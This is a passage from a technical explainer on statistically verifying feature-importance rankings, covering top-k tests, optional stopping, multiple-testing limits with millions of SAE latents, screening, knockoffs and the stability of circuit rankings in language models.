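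The auditor also has to choose k in advance. With k fixed at 3, the set A, B and C passes easily, because the closest pair across the cut, C and D, is 8.3 standard errors apart. The guarantee does not cover an auditor who picks 3 after noticing that gap. Suppose ten features form five exactly tied pairs, with large gaps between the pairs. Lists of one, three, five, seven and nine features each split a tied pair, and each has a 5% chance of passing. An auditor who tried every k and reported all the lists that passed would have a 23% chance of reporting at least one false list.

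An audit can report both kinds of result by splitting the 5% error equally between them. In the example, A still passes at the 2.5% level, and the simultaneous intervals are the same at 97.5% as at 95%. The auditor can report, with 95% confidence overall, that A is first and that all five intervals hold. Since A is above B, B's interval shrinks from [1, 3] to [2, 3].

The gain in power increases with the number of features. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) compares verification with Tukey's test. For independent scores, Tukey's threshold grows at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, while the verification threshold stays at 1.96 standard errors. With equal standard errors, Tukey's threshold is 2.73 for five features and 3.54 for 20. Sood proves that, for a fixed k, verification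 accepts every top-k set that Tukey's test accepts, and some others.

### Results on five datasets

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the procedures on neural networks trained on five public datasets with between 12 and 30 input variables. For each dataset, they ranked the inputs by SHAP value separately for 30 predictions. Exact SHAP values would have taken too long to compute, so they estimated them with two sampling methods, Shapley Sampling and KernelSHAP, and ran each 50 times per prediction. The model and the observation stayed the same across runs, so the rankings varied only because of the random sampling.

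They tested the order procedure and the set procedure (with k = 5) at target error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, for a total of 60 settings. For each setting they reported the highest error rate among the 30 predictions. All were within their targets, and the largest were 4%, 8% and 12%, respectively.

These results suggest that the procedures were cautious. With 50 runs per prediction, an error rate of 4% is two errors. If the true error rate had been 5% for all 30 predictions, at least one would almost certainly have had an observed rate of 10% or more by chance.

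Goldwasser and Hooker did not know the true rankings, so they treated the most common ranking in the 50 runs as the truth. To justify this, they calculate that a wrong ranking would have about a one in 10¹⁹ chance of appearing in 40 or more runs. This assumes that the most common ranking did appear that often. The error rates do not show that it did, because a run that verified nothing counted as free of error. If two leading features are nearly tied, each may come first in about half the runs, and the more common order could easily be wrong. If they are exactly tied, verifying either as first is an error, but this scoring would count only about half of those errors. The results are therefore most convincing for predictions in which the procedures usually verified something.

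Even the more powerful test often could not verify which input ranked first. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, it failed to do so at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the predictions. The median number of verified ranks was one, and it rose to two when Goldwasser and Hooker allowed a 20% error rate. The best case had six. Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals, which need Holm's correction for 380 tests with 20 inputs, tended to determine fewer of the top ranks.

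A lender who tells a rejected applicant which factor counted most against them would therefore often be naming a factor that SHAP sampling had not reliably shown to rank first. More computation can reduce this uncertainty without new data on applicants.

### When the scores are correlated

Goldwasser and Hooker's tests assume that the features' scores are independent. Shapley Sampling satisfies this assumption because it draws separate random groups of inputs for each feature. KernelSHAP estimates all the SHAP values from the same groups, so the errors in those values can be correlated.

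In an appendix, Goldwasser and Hooker consider tests that allow for correlation and decide against them. The p-value above holds the other features' scores fixed. If scores are correlated, a fixed score carries information about the two features under test, and how much depends on that score's unknown true value. They could remove these unknowns only by assuming that holding the other scores fixed never changes the order of the two features' expected scores. They show that this assumption could easily fail. Suppose feature 1 is truly above feature 2, and feature 2's score is positively correlated with feature 3's. When feature 3's score is unusually high, feature 2's expected score also rises, perhaps above feature 1's.

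They rely instead on the experiments, in which KernelSHAP stayed within the target in all 30 of its settings. This is evidence only for weakly correlated estimates. KernelSHAP's estimates must add up to a fixed total, so their errors sum to zero. With equal variances, this implies an average correlation of −0.09 for 12 inputs and −0.03 for 30. The global scores in an audit can be much more strongly correlated, and assuming independence would then cause the same problems for these tests as for rank intervals.

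For top-k sets, Sood solves the problem by holding different quantities fixed. Each pair of one listed and one unlisted feature has a standardized gap, which is the difference between their scores divided by its standard error. Sood subtracts from every other gap the part that can be predicted from the gap under test. The remainders are independent of the gap under test, so holding them fixed brings in no unknown true scores. The test is valid for any known covariance matrix, provided that the scores are jointly normal and no two are perfectly correlated. In practice an auditor would estimate the matrix, which is reasonable with a large sample.

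The simplest version of Sood's test uses only the smallest standardized gap between a listed and an unlisted feature. If that gap exceeds 1.96, the auditor can report the list at the 5% level. The auditor can compute the correct standard errors from paired differences in the attribution table. In the five-feature example, the standard error of 0.03 is already for paired differences, so A's first place does not depend on assuming independence.

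This shortcut can miss sets that the full test would verify. Sood built an example with strong negative correlations to show this. Among the simulated samples in which the truly best item came first, the full test verified that item in all of them, and the shortcut did so in fewer than 6%. Sood's result covers a set of fixed size, including first place alone, but not the step-by-step procedure for lower ranks.

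### Sampling until the ranking passes

Collecting more samples and retesting a failed ranking until it passes, a practice called optional stopping, inflates the error rate, as it does for rank intervals. For two tied features, one check gives a false result 5% of the time, ten equally spaced checks about 19%, and 50 checks about 32%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false result is eventually certain.

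Goldwasser and Hooker propose two ways to keep sampling. The first is based on Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. After each batch of samples, the analyst divides the probability of the data if there is a real difference by their probability if the features are tied. The analyst declares a difference when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the accepted probability of missing a real difference. With α at 10% and β at 20%, the threshold is 8.

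Wald's test requires the analyst to specify the size of the real difference in advance. If the features are tied, the likelihood ratio then averages 1 at every sample size, so it is unlikely ever to become large. Goldwasser and Hooker use the observed gap instead, so the alternative hypothesis changes with the data and this argument no longer applies.

When two tied features are far ahead of the rest and have equal standard errors, a ratio of 8 corresponds to a gap of about 2.35 standard errors. In this case, a single check would give a false result 2% of the time, but the error rate would reach 10% after about 15 equally spaced checks. Goldwasser and Hooker allowed up to 50 checks, one after every 1,000 samples. Their claim that the test is valid at any sample size is therefore too strong, although the excess error would be smaller for features that are not exactly tied.

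Their second method, StableSHAP, discards the samples for both features whenever a comparison between them fails. It then estimates how many new samples would be enough, draws them and tests again. For equal sample sizes, the estimate is

$$n'=\left(\frac{1.96}{x_i-x_j}\right)^2(v_i+v_j)$$

at the 5% level, where v_i and v_j are the variances of single samples. Fresh data make each new test independent of the failed ones, but every test uses the full α. Two tied features have a 5% chance of a false result on each attempt, and over five attempts this adds up to 23%. StableSHAP's limit of 10,000 samples per feature restricts the number of attempts but does not correct for them.

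In the experiments, both methods kept their error rates within the targets wherever they produced a result. StableSHAP's highest error rates were 10% and 20%, equal to the targets. The table includes only predictions for which the method verified the ranking in at least 90% of runs, so it omits the close rankings where false results are most likely. The ratio test made fewer errors but often failed to finish. In nine out of ten settings, it could not reliably verify the order of the top five inputs within 50,000 samples.

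StableSHAP concentrates its samples on the inputs whose order is uncertain. For one prediction about a person's income, it took only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which clearly ranked first. Ordinary Shapley Sampling made more ranking errors with the same total number of samples.

An auditor can keep this benefit and avoid repeated testing by using a pilot sample to find which pairs are close and how much data they need, then running a single final test on fresh data. The auditor can also use the pilot to choose k, because the final test does not reuse the pilot data. The formula for n′ gives too small a sample for this purpose, because it sets the expected gap at exactly 1.96 standard errors, which the new sample will reach only about half the time. In the five-feature example, B and C are one standard error apart after 100 observations. The formula gives about 384 observations,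 but an 80% chance of separating B from C would require about 785, assuming that the observed gap is the true one.

### Accepting a near miss

No amount of sampling can verify a list whose last member is truly tied with a feature outside it. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, avoid this dead end by accepting a list that is nearly right. They work on credit decisions, where US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons. Their guarantee has a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If Φ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest true score, then

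$$P\bigl(\Phi_i\ge\Phi_{(k)}-\varepsilon\ \text{for every listed feature }i\bigr)\ge1-\delta$$

A feature outside the true top k may appear on the list if its true score is within ε of the k-th highest.

The algorithm gives each of the p features a confidence interval for its score, with an error probability of δ/p. It stops when the highest upper bound among the other features is at most ε above the lowest lower bound among the current top k. Until then, it can direct new samples to the features that determine these two bounds. On common credit datasets, this approach needed about a fifth as many samples as waiting for every interval to become narrower than ε.

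In the five-feature example with δ at 5%, each interval extends about 0.055 on either side of the score. The upper end for C (0.455) is 0.08 above the lower end for B (0.375), so the list of A and B passes if the tolerance is 0.08. An auditor who considers a difference of 0.08 unimportant can use this list, even though the exact test for the top two failed.

As worded, the guarantee would allow a list to omit the highest-scoring feature. If three features have true scores of 10, 5 and 4.9, a top-2 list containing only the last two satisfies it with a tolerance of 0.1. The stopping rule prevents this if all the intervals are correct, because it then ensures that no omitted feature is more than ε above any listed one. But the intervals are designed for a single look at the data. Kariyappa and colleagues divide δ among the features but not among the repeated checks, so optional stopping can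 raise the error rate here too.

Because of the tolerance, an acceptable list can omit a protected attribute whose true score is slightly above that of the last listed feature. Such a list can give an applicant reasons that are close to the most important ones, but an audit cannot use it to show that the attribute is outside the top k.

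## What happens with thousands or millions of features?

Simultaneous intervals for p features require p(p − 1) one-sided tests, one for each ordered pair. Seven inputs require 42 tests, while the roughly 2 million SAE latents in OpenAI's latent-attribution study would require about four trillion.

For normally distributed errors and α at 5%, the gap between two scores must exceed this many standard errors to pass the Bonferroni correction or the first step of Holm's procedure:

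| Features | Ordered pairs | Cut-off for each test | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 870 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 |
| 32,768 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.5 |
| 2 million | 4 × 10¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.6 |

The critical value grows slowly with the number of features p, roughly as 2√(ln p), because the tails of a normal distribution are very thin. It only doubles when p goes from 30 to 2 million. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap of a given size would take about four times as much data.

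The larger difficulty is that more features crowd the scores closer together. Suppose that the scores are spread evenly over a range of 100 standard errors. With 30 features, neighbouring scores are about 3.4 standard errors apart, so a feature in the middle has an interval of about three ranks. With 2 million features in the same range, about 300,000 are within 7.6 standard errors of the middle one, so its interval covers about 300,000 ranks. Even at the old critical value of 3.9, it would cover more than 150,000.

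Mogstad and colleagues found short intervals for the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States, but much less informative ones for all commuting zones, and for counties and Census tracts. Crowding is probably only part of the reason, because estimates for small places are also noisier.

Crowding affects the top of a ranking less if a few features score far above the rest. To certify those few, an auditor still needs tests that are accurate at a p-value cut-off of about 10⁻¹⁴.

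### Thirty-five pairs and 2 million latents

In the first case of OpenAI's study, the ranking rests on 35 pairs of completions, so each comparison of two latents has 35 differences. The sign-flip test is exact and does not assume normality. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, traces it to Ronald Fisher's 1935 analysis of Charles Darwin's maize plants. The test requires the differences to be independent and symmetric about their means, so if two latents are tied, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The analyst adds up the differences under every possible combination of signs, and the one-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose sum is at least as large as the observed sum.

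Darwin's 15 pairs of plants give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and 35 pairs of completions give 2³⁵. The smallest possible p-value is 2⁻³⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, when one latent outscores the other in all 35 pairs. The cut-off for 2 million latents is more than 2,000 times smaller than that. Whatever the data, Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value, so no comparison succeeds and every interval runs from rank 1 to rank 2 million.

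The test needs at least 47 pairs to place any latent above another, and with exactly 47, the higher latent must win every time. The second case has 148 pairs, well above this minimum.

The paired t-test has no such floor because it assumes a shape for the distribution of the differences. With 35 differences, the average difference must be about 12.6 standard errors to reach the cut-off, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard error were known exactly, 7.6 standard errors would be enough. Suppose, as before, that a latent's scores vary between pairs with a standard deviation equal to their mean. Its average is then √35, or about 5.9, standard errors above zero, so the t-test could not place it above a latent that scores zero on every pair. Doing so would take about 85 pairs.

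These figures also assume that the differences are normally distributed far into the tail, and 35 differences are too few to check this. Fan, Hall and Yao studied this problem for gene data in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests*, since researchers may test thousands of genes with only six samples. In their example, a t statistic of 6.7 from six observations has a two-sided p-value of 0.1% under the t-distribution and about 2 in 100 billion under the normal distribution. Both distributions only approximate the true one.

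The main source of error is skewness, a measure of asymmetry, written κ. If Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, the chance that a t statistic T exceeds x when there is no real difference is approximately

$$P(T>x)\approx Q(x)\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\kappa x^3}{3\sqrt n}\Bigr)$$

Because x is cubed, small departures from symmetry matter in the far tail. With 1,000 rows and a skewness of −0.5, false positives are about 1.4 times as common as intended at the critical value for 30 features. At the critical value for 2 million features, the formula gives about ten times the intended rate, though it is less reliable that far out.

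Fan, Hall and Yao prove that the error rate of many t-tests stays accurate if the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the cube root of the sample size. If the logarithm grows faster, the error rate stays accurate only if the average skewness vanishes. Calibrating each test by the bootstrap raises the limit to nearly the square root of the sample size, at least for bounded data. These results describe growth rates, so they set no exact limit for one sample. Still, with four trillion tests and a sample of 35, the logarithm of the number of tests is 29, far above both the cube root of the sample size (3.3) and the square root (5.9).

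### One threshold for all pairs

Estimating a p-value near 10⁻¹⁴ by random resampling would take about 10¹⁴ resamples for each pair. A few thousand resamples are enough for a joint test, which only requires estimating the value that the largest error among all pairs exceeds 5% of the time.

Computing the largest error over all pairs still looks expensive. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) points out that the Westfall–Young method, if programmed naively, recalculates every test in every resample. For 2 million latents, that means about two trillion pairs each time. But there is a shortcut if the gaps are left in the units of the scores, as in one of the bootstrap methods that Bazylik and colleagues describe. Let e_j be the difference between feature j's score in a resample and its observed score. Then

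$$\max_{j,k}|e_j-e_k|=\max_j e_j-\min_j e_j$$

The largest difference between any two errors is the highest error minus the lowest. After computing the p errors, the analyst can find this difference in a single pass, which takes about p operations instead of the roughly p² needed for comparing every pair. An error that all features share cancels, because it moves the highest and the lowest equally.

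If c is the value that this range exceeds in 5% of resamples, the analyst declares one feature above another when their observed scores differ by more than c. The intervals are

$$L_j=1+\#\{k:\hat\Phi_k>\hat\Phi_j+c\},\qquad U_j=p-\#\{k:\hat\Phi_k<\hat\Phi_j-c\}$$

Once the scores are sorted, a quick search finds both counts for each feature, so no step requires a list of all pairs.

The joint test's threshold is hardly lower than Bonferroni's. For 2 million independent, normal scores with equal standard errors, it is about 7.5 standard errors of a difference instead of 7.6. The joint test gains power because it does not rely on an extreme p-value for each pair of latents, and because many latents may contribute almost no noise. Suppose that 100 latents have true scores of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 across the sampled pairs, and that all the others have scores close to zero with little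 variation. With a sample of 35 pairs, each of the 100 has a standard error of 0.17. If their errors are independent and normal, the threshold c is about 1.03, slightly more than the difference of about 1 between a typical member of the 100 and the rest. The sample is therefore almost large enough to separate them, whereas the t-test would need at least about 85 pairs.

The drawback is that a single threshold, in score units, applies to every pair, and the noisiest features determine it. If ten latents have a standard error of 1 and all the others 0.01, the threshold c is about 4.5. The order of two low-noise latents whose scores differ by 1 would then remain undecided, although that gap is about 70 times its standard error. Dividing each column by its own standard error would equalize the noise, but it would also change what the ranking measures and put steady latents above important ones.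 Dividing each gap by its own standard error is legitimate, but the shortcut then no longer works because every pair has a different divisor.

The Klein method, which compares separate intervals for the scores, is a useful compromise. It needs only p intervals and lets each feature keep its own standard error. It requires a larger gap between two scores than direct tests do, but this disadvantage shrinks as the list grows. With independent errors of equal size and the Bonferroni correction, two intervals in a list of five features stop overlapping at a gap of 3.6 standard errors of the difference, compared with 2.8 for direct tests. For 2 million features, the figures are 7.9 and 7.6. Direct comparison is better when scores are strongly correlated, because errors that the features share cancel when one score is subtracted from the other but still widen the separate intervals.

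### Heavy tails

*Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* shows that a joint threshold can be accurate even when there are far more features than rows. The theory needs tails that are not too heavy, and Kock and Preinerstorfer (2023), in *A remark on moment-dependent phase transitions in high-dimensional Gaussian approximations*, show how sharply it can fail otherwise. They measure the weight of the tails by m, the highest power of the data that has a finite average. A small m means heavy tails. For n rows, the limit on the number of averages is about

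$$n^{\,m/2-1}$$

Below this limit, thresholds from the normal distribution give the intended error rate. If the number of averages grows faster than the limit, the probability of a false finding tends to 100% for some distributions, even if the averages are independent and the analyst knows their variances. For the limit to reach 2 million, m must be about 6 with 1,000 rows and about 10 with 35 rows. These figures again come from rates rather than exact limits, but they show that a short table with millions of columns requires very light tails.

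Resampling does not solve the problem. *Robust Max Statistics for High-Dimensional Inference* (2024) cites simulations in which the multiplier bootstrap performs poorly when tails are heavy and features far outnumber rows. One cause is that resampling cannot draw a value missing from the sample. Suppose a latent scores 10,000 on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the others, so its true score is 10. A sample of 35 prompts has a 97% chance of including none of the high-scoring ones. The latent's observed score is then zero, with no apparent uncertainty, and the method could confidently rank a latent with a steady score of 5 above it. Auditors looking for rare but severe behaviour should therefore include prompts likely to trigger it, and state that the true scores refer to that mix of prompts.

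### Scores at or near zero

Long lists usually contain many features with almost no importance. Neuhof and Benjamini trained a place-matching model on the public Nomao dataset and found that 31 of its 118 inputs were tied at zero importance. The wide intervals of those 31 inputs raise the average width for the whole list. The researchers conclude that the method needs a filtering step.

Filtering does little for the other 87 inputs. Removing the 31 reduces the number of tests from 13,806 to 7,482, but the critical value falls only from 4.5 to 4.4. An auditor can safely remove an input if the model's structure shows that it is unused, for example if no tree ever splits on it, because its true score is then known to be zero. A score of zero in the sample alone would not prove that the true score is zero.

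This filter would probably remove few SAE latents or none. An SAE sets most latents to zero at any given token, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out that step when they calculate attributions. They project the model's activations onto each latent's direction, and the result is rarely exactly zero. Nearly all of the 2 million latents therefore have a nonzero score, and most of those scores may be too close together to rank.

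Near-zero scores also affect the choice between standardized and unstandardized gaps. As in the earlier polling example, dividing by a standard error of zero can make the threshold infinite. Bazylik and colleagues add that it can also make the threshold too low if, in many resamples, neither of two parties with equal observed shares has a supporter. The standardized gap is then zero divided by zero, which they count as zero. In their simulations, the standardized bootstrap sometimes fell short of its stated coverage with small samples or many parties, while the unstandardized version did so only with very small samples.

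Unstandardized gaps avoid this because a feature with almost no variation hardly affects the range. *A scale-free density bound for Gaussian maxima* (2026) supports their use with approximations for the largest of many averages, which hold even when many of those averages have very small variances.

### Screening on separate data

Another way to shorten the list is to use one part of the data to pick promising features, then rank only those features using the rest of the data. Fan, Hall and Yao conclude that researchers need some form of screening when there are too many tests for the sample size.

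Guo and colleagues divided their prompts in this way, using 7,063 to choose candidate latents and 1,755 others for every gradient and intervention. They were not building rank intervals, but the same design would work for rank intervals too. The list of candidates depends only on the first part of the data, so intervals computed from the second part have 95% coverage for whichever list the first part produces. Related prompts, such as those from one template, have to stay in the same part.

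Screening and ranking on the same data breaks this guarantee. Suppose one latent has a true score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and 2 million others have true scores of zero with standard errors of 1. An auditor keeps the ten latents whose scores are largest relative to their standard errors. The first latent is kept because its score is about 10 standard errors. The other nine come from the 2 million and have scores of about 4.4 or more purely by chance.

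If the auditor ranks the ten using the same data and corrects for 90 tests, the critical value is 3.3. Each lucky latent is at least 3.9 standard errors above the steady one, so the steady latent, the only one that matters, gets the interval [10, 10] although it truly ranks first. The screen searched 2 million latents for high scores, but the correction allowed for only ten. On new data, the lucky latents would score around zero.

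An auditor with only one dataset can correct for all p features and then show just the intervals of the top-ranked ones. This is safe because the coverage guarantee applies to all p intervals jointly, so it still holds for any subset chosen after seeing the ranking.

Ranks computed after screening are ranks among the candidates only. Suppose a latent has the interval [3, 8] among 100 candidates. At least two candidates are above it, so it cannot rank better than third among all 2 million latents either. But it could rank worse than eighth, because latents that the screen discarded may also be above it. The intervals can therefore show that a candidate is outside the overall top k, but not that it is inside.

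To certify overall top ranks, the auditor must also compare each candidate with every discarded latent on the second part of the data. With 100 candidates, the total is about 200 million tests instead of four trillion, and the critical value is 6.2.

Splitting also leaves less data for each step. If an auditor used 17 of OpenAI's 35 pairs for screening and ranked 100 candidates with the other 18, Holm's first cut-off would be 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the smallest possible p-value of the sign-flip test would be 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. A comparison could pass that first cut-off only if one latent outscored the other in all 18 pairs. It would be better to use all 35 pairs for screening and generate new completions, preferably from new prompts, for the ranking.

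### Controlling the false discovery rate instead

Researchers with thousands of candidates often control the false discovery rate, which is more lenient than the familywise error rate. They usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times q/N, where q is the target rate. It then rejects the hypotheses for that p-value and all those before it. Guo and colleagues used this procedure to choose their candidates.

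Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used another method, knockoffs, to look for SAE latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents that were most active on average, out of 32,768, because estimating the correlations between latents reliably requires more sentences than latents. This screen did not use the labels, so it could not favour latents that matched them by chance, but it may have discarded rarely active latents that matter.

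A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activity. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but the program creates it without looking at the labels. Enkhbayar fitted a model that predicts sentiment from the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs together. If β_j is the model's weight on latent j and β̃_j the weight on its knockoff, the test statistic is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

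A latent that adds nothing to the other latents' information about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many useless ones have reached t by chance. The method selects every latent with W at or above the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

With q at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The rule implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

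If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false selections is at most 10%, or about 13 of the 129. This is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and any one list may contain a larger share, so Enkhbayar's claim that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false is too strong. The study also treats the other 75% of the 512 as noise, but some of them may have a signal too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences.

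The main assumption is that the knockoffs imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents' activity were normally distributed. But SAE latents are inactive most of the time, and the one with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normal variable with the same mean and variance has a quite different distribution, so a useless latent and its knockoff may not be equally likely to appear more important. The 10% guarantee is therefore only approximate here, and the study does not measure the size of the error.

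Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would not certify any ranks, because it compares each latent only with its own knockoff copy, not with other latents. Enkhbayar lists the leading latents in order of W (1.553 for the first, 1.498 for the second), but the guarantee covers only which latents are selected, not their order. The knockoffs are also random, so another run could reverse the order. W measures how much a latent adds to a prediction of the labels, not its average contribution to the language model's output.

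Controlling the false discovery rate of the pairwise comparisons would not produce simultaneous rank intervals either. The proof of their coverage requires a 95% probability that all the verdicts are correct together. A false discovery rate of 5% allows an average of 50,000 false verdicts in a million, and any one of them could make an interval wrong.

Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable in the screening step, where a wrong candidate only leads to some extra testing. The auditor can then build rank intervals for the candidates using new data. However, if the screen selects latents that predict labels and the ranking uses attribution, the screen may discard latents that would have ranked high.

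## Which sources of variation do the intervals cover?

The tests behind the intervals use only the variation between rows of the score table. If the model, the prompt template or a setting of the attribution method is the same in every row, the intervals do not account for how changing it would affect the ranking. They show how the ranking might change if the auditor repeated the study with new rows of the same kind and kept everything else the same.

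A ranking can therefore have narrow intervals and still change when someone retrains the model or rewords the prompts. To include a source of variation, the auditor has to let it vary independently from row to row:

| What could change the ranking | What each row must be | What the true ranks then describe |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of observations | One observation from the population of interest | This model on that population |
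| Random sampling inside the method | One run, or one observation with its own random draws | The method's average result |
| Training of the model | One newly trained model | The average of models trained this way |
| Wording of prompts | One template, averaged over its prompts | The task across templates of that kind |
| Random corruption of prompts | One prompt with its own random corruption | The average effect of corruptions of that kind |
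| Choice of baseline, type of corruption or other settings | No suitable row (a separate ranking for each choice) | This model as measured with that choice |

Neuhof and Benjamini's framework quantifies one source at a time, which they consider reasonable when a single source causes most of the variation. An auditor who needs to cover two sources can redraw both for every row, for example by training a new model and scoring it on a fresh sample of observations. The intervals then cover both sources but do not show how much each contributes.

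### The population behind the observations

When rows are observations, the intervals apply to the population from which the auditor sampled them. Suppose income has a mean absolute SHAP value of 30 points among salaried loan applicants and 10 among self-employed ones, while debts have 15 and 25. If 80% of applicants are salaried, income averages 26 points and debts 17, so income ranks higher. If only 20% are salaried, debts rank higher, with 23 points to 14 for income, even though the model is the same.

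Statisticians call such a change in the population a distribution shift. A larger sample from the old population would not reveal it. An auditor who recorded each applicant's type of employment can reweight the rows to match the new mix. This works only if the scores within each group stay the same and the old sample contains enough people from both groups.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) shows how much a ranking can depend on the inputs even within one simple task. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each type, Sun scored more than 79,000 connections inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and compared the rankings by their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Sun linked the types with a correlation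 of at least 0.6, they formed about five separate groups. For example, problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed between groups, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

The correlations are calculated over all the connections, most of which probably matter little, so they do not show how much the top of the ranking changed. Estimation error also lowers them. Still, they are a reason to sample problems in the proportions in which they occur when the model is used.

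### Random sampling inside the method

Goldwasser and Hooker's rows were repeated SHAP runs on a single prediction, so their results cover only the error from SHAP's random sampling. An auditor who uses one observation per row does not need repeated runs if the program makes new random draws for each observation, because the scatter between rows then includes the sampling error. If the program instead draws one set of reference records and uses it for every observation, the error from that draw is common to all rows, so the intervals do not cover it.

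Taking absolute values can also make sampling error look like importance. Suppose an input's exact SHAP value is zero for every observation, but sampling adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The absolute values then average 0.8 points, and adding observations does not shrink this average, so the input could rank above one that moves every prediction by half a point. Neuhof and Benjamini avoid this by computing SHAP values exactly. An auditor who cannot do so needs more random draws per observation as well as more observations.

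### This model, or models trained this way

Neuhof and Benjamini use COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to show how the intervals can include the effect of training. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained several random forests with the same settings, each on 3,000 records, and calculated every forest's permutation importance on the same 600 records. Each row of the score table holds the results for one forest. They built one set of intervals from 10 forests and another from 40.

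The forests had almost the same accuracy, 88.3% give or take half a percentage point, but the ranking from 10 forests was still uncertain. Neuhof and Benjamini take this as evidence that the choice of training records can affect what a model learns about its inputs.

When each row is a model, an input's true score is its average importance across models trained in the same way, rather than its importance to one model. Suppose one input outscores another by 0.010 on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.020 between models. With 10 models, the standard error of the average gap is 0.0063, too large to settle the order. With 40, it is 0.0032, so the average gap is more than three standard errors above zero. But if the gaps are normally distributed, the order is reversed in 31% of individual models, possibly including the deployed one, however many models the auditor trains.

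An audit of a deployed model needs observations as rows and the model held fixed. Retraining matters when the claim is about the training procedure, for example if a lender retrains its model every month and wants the finding to remain valid. Even then, the average over many models does not show what next month's model will do, so the lender should also report the share of retrained models in which the input was in the top k.

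The training sets need to be independent too. Two random samples of 3,000 from 6,172 records have almost half their members in common, so the COMPAS forests are more alike than forests trained on new defendants would be. If a score depended on the training records as a simple average does, the standard error for a claim about new training data would be about three times too small with 10 forests and about six times too small with 40. Adding forests narrows the intervals around the ranking for these 6,172 records, not around the ranking for defendants in general.

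This design also requires each feature to exist in every model. Income is the same input in all 40 forests, but a neuron in one language model usually has no exact counterpart in another trained from a different random start. When the features are internal units, the rows therefore normally have to be prompts.

### How much top lists change inside language models

Most evidence about rankings of internal units comes from research on circuits, which are small sets of connections or components that researchers consider responsible for a model's behaviour on a task. To score a connection, researchers replace its activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt, one altered so that the right answer is different, and measure how far the output changes. They average the scores over prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections, so a circuit is close to a top-k list.

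Méloux and colleagues tested how stable these lists are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the latter's instruction-tuned version. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, completing a sentence with the right person's name, and completing a range of years with a later year. Exact scores require separate runs for every connection and prompt, so they computed them only in GPT-2 small. For all three models they used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the scores from gradients.

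They then changed the data in three ways and compared the resulting circuits. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The right-hand column, an average of their published results, includes only the five combinations of model and task that they tested in all three ways:

| Change to the data | Average overlap, all combinations tested | Average overlap, same five combinations |
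|---|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap datasets (prompts redrawn with replacement) | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If two lists have the same length, an overlap of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their members. The bootstrap results ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-trained Llama model on the year task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verbs.

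The comparison by Méloux and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.75 suggests that something else differed, such as the amount of data. The circuits also differed in quality. On the name task, bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

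They recommend that researchers publish the average overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations reaches 0.8. The average overlap is a useful warning, but it does not show which members of the list are secure, and it has no guaranteed error rate. Rank intervals with prompts as rows show which members are secure and have a guaranteed error rate.

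Part of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues measure this resampling variance separately from the effect of rephrasing. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps and measure the slope of the output at each step. EAP-IG weights all steps equally, while CEAP weights each step by how much the connection's activity changed during that step. The circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more. A better scoring method may therefore narrow rank intervals without more data.

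Wu and colleagues also examine sample-wise variance, which is how much one circuit's success in reproducing the model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. The circuit scores extremely poorly on some prompts, mainly because the measure divides by the size of the model's own response, which can be close to zero. This variance is not evidence that the ranking is unstable.

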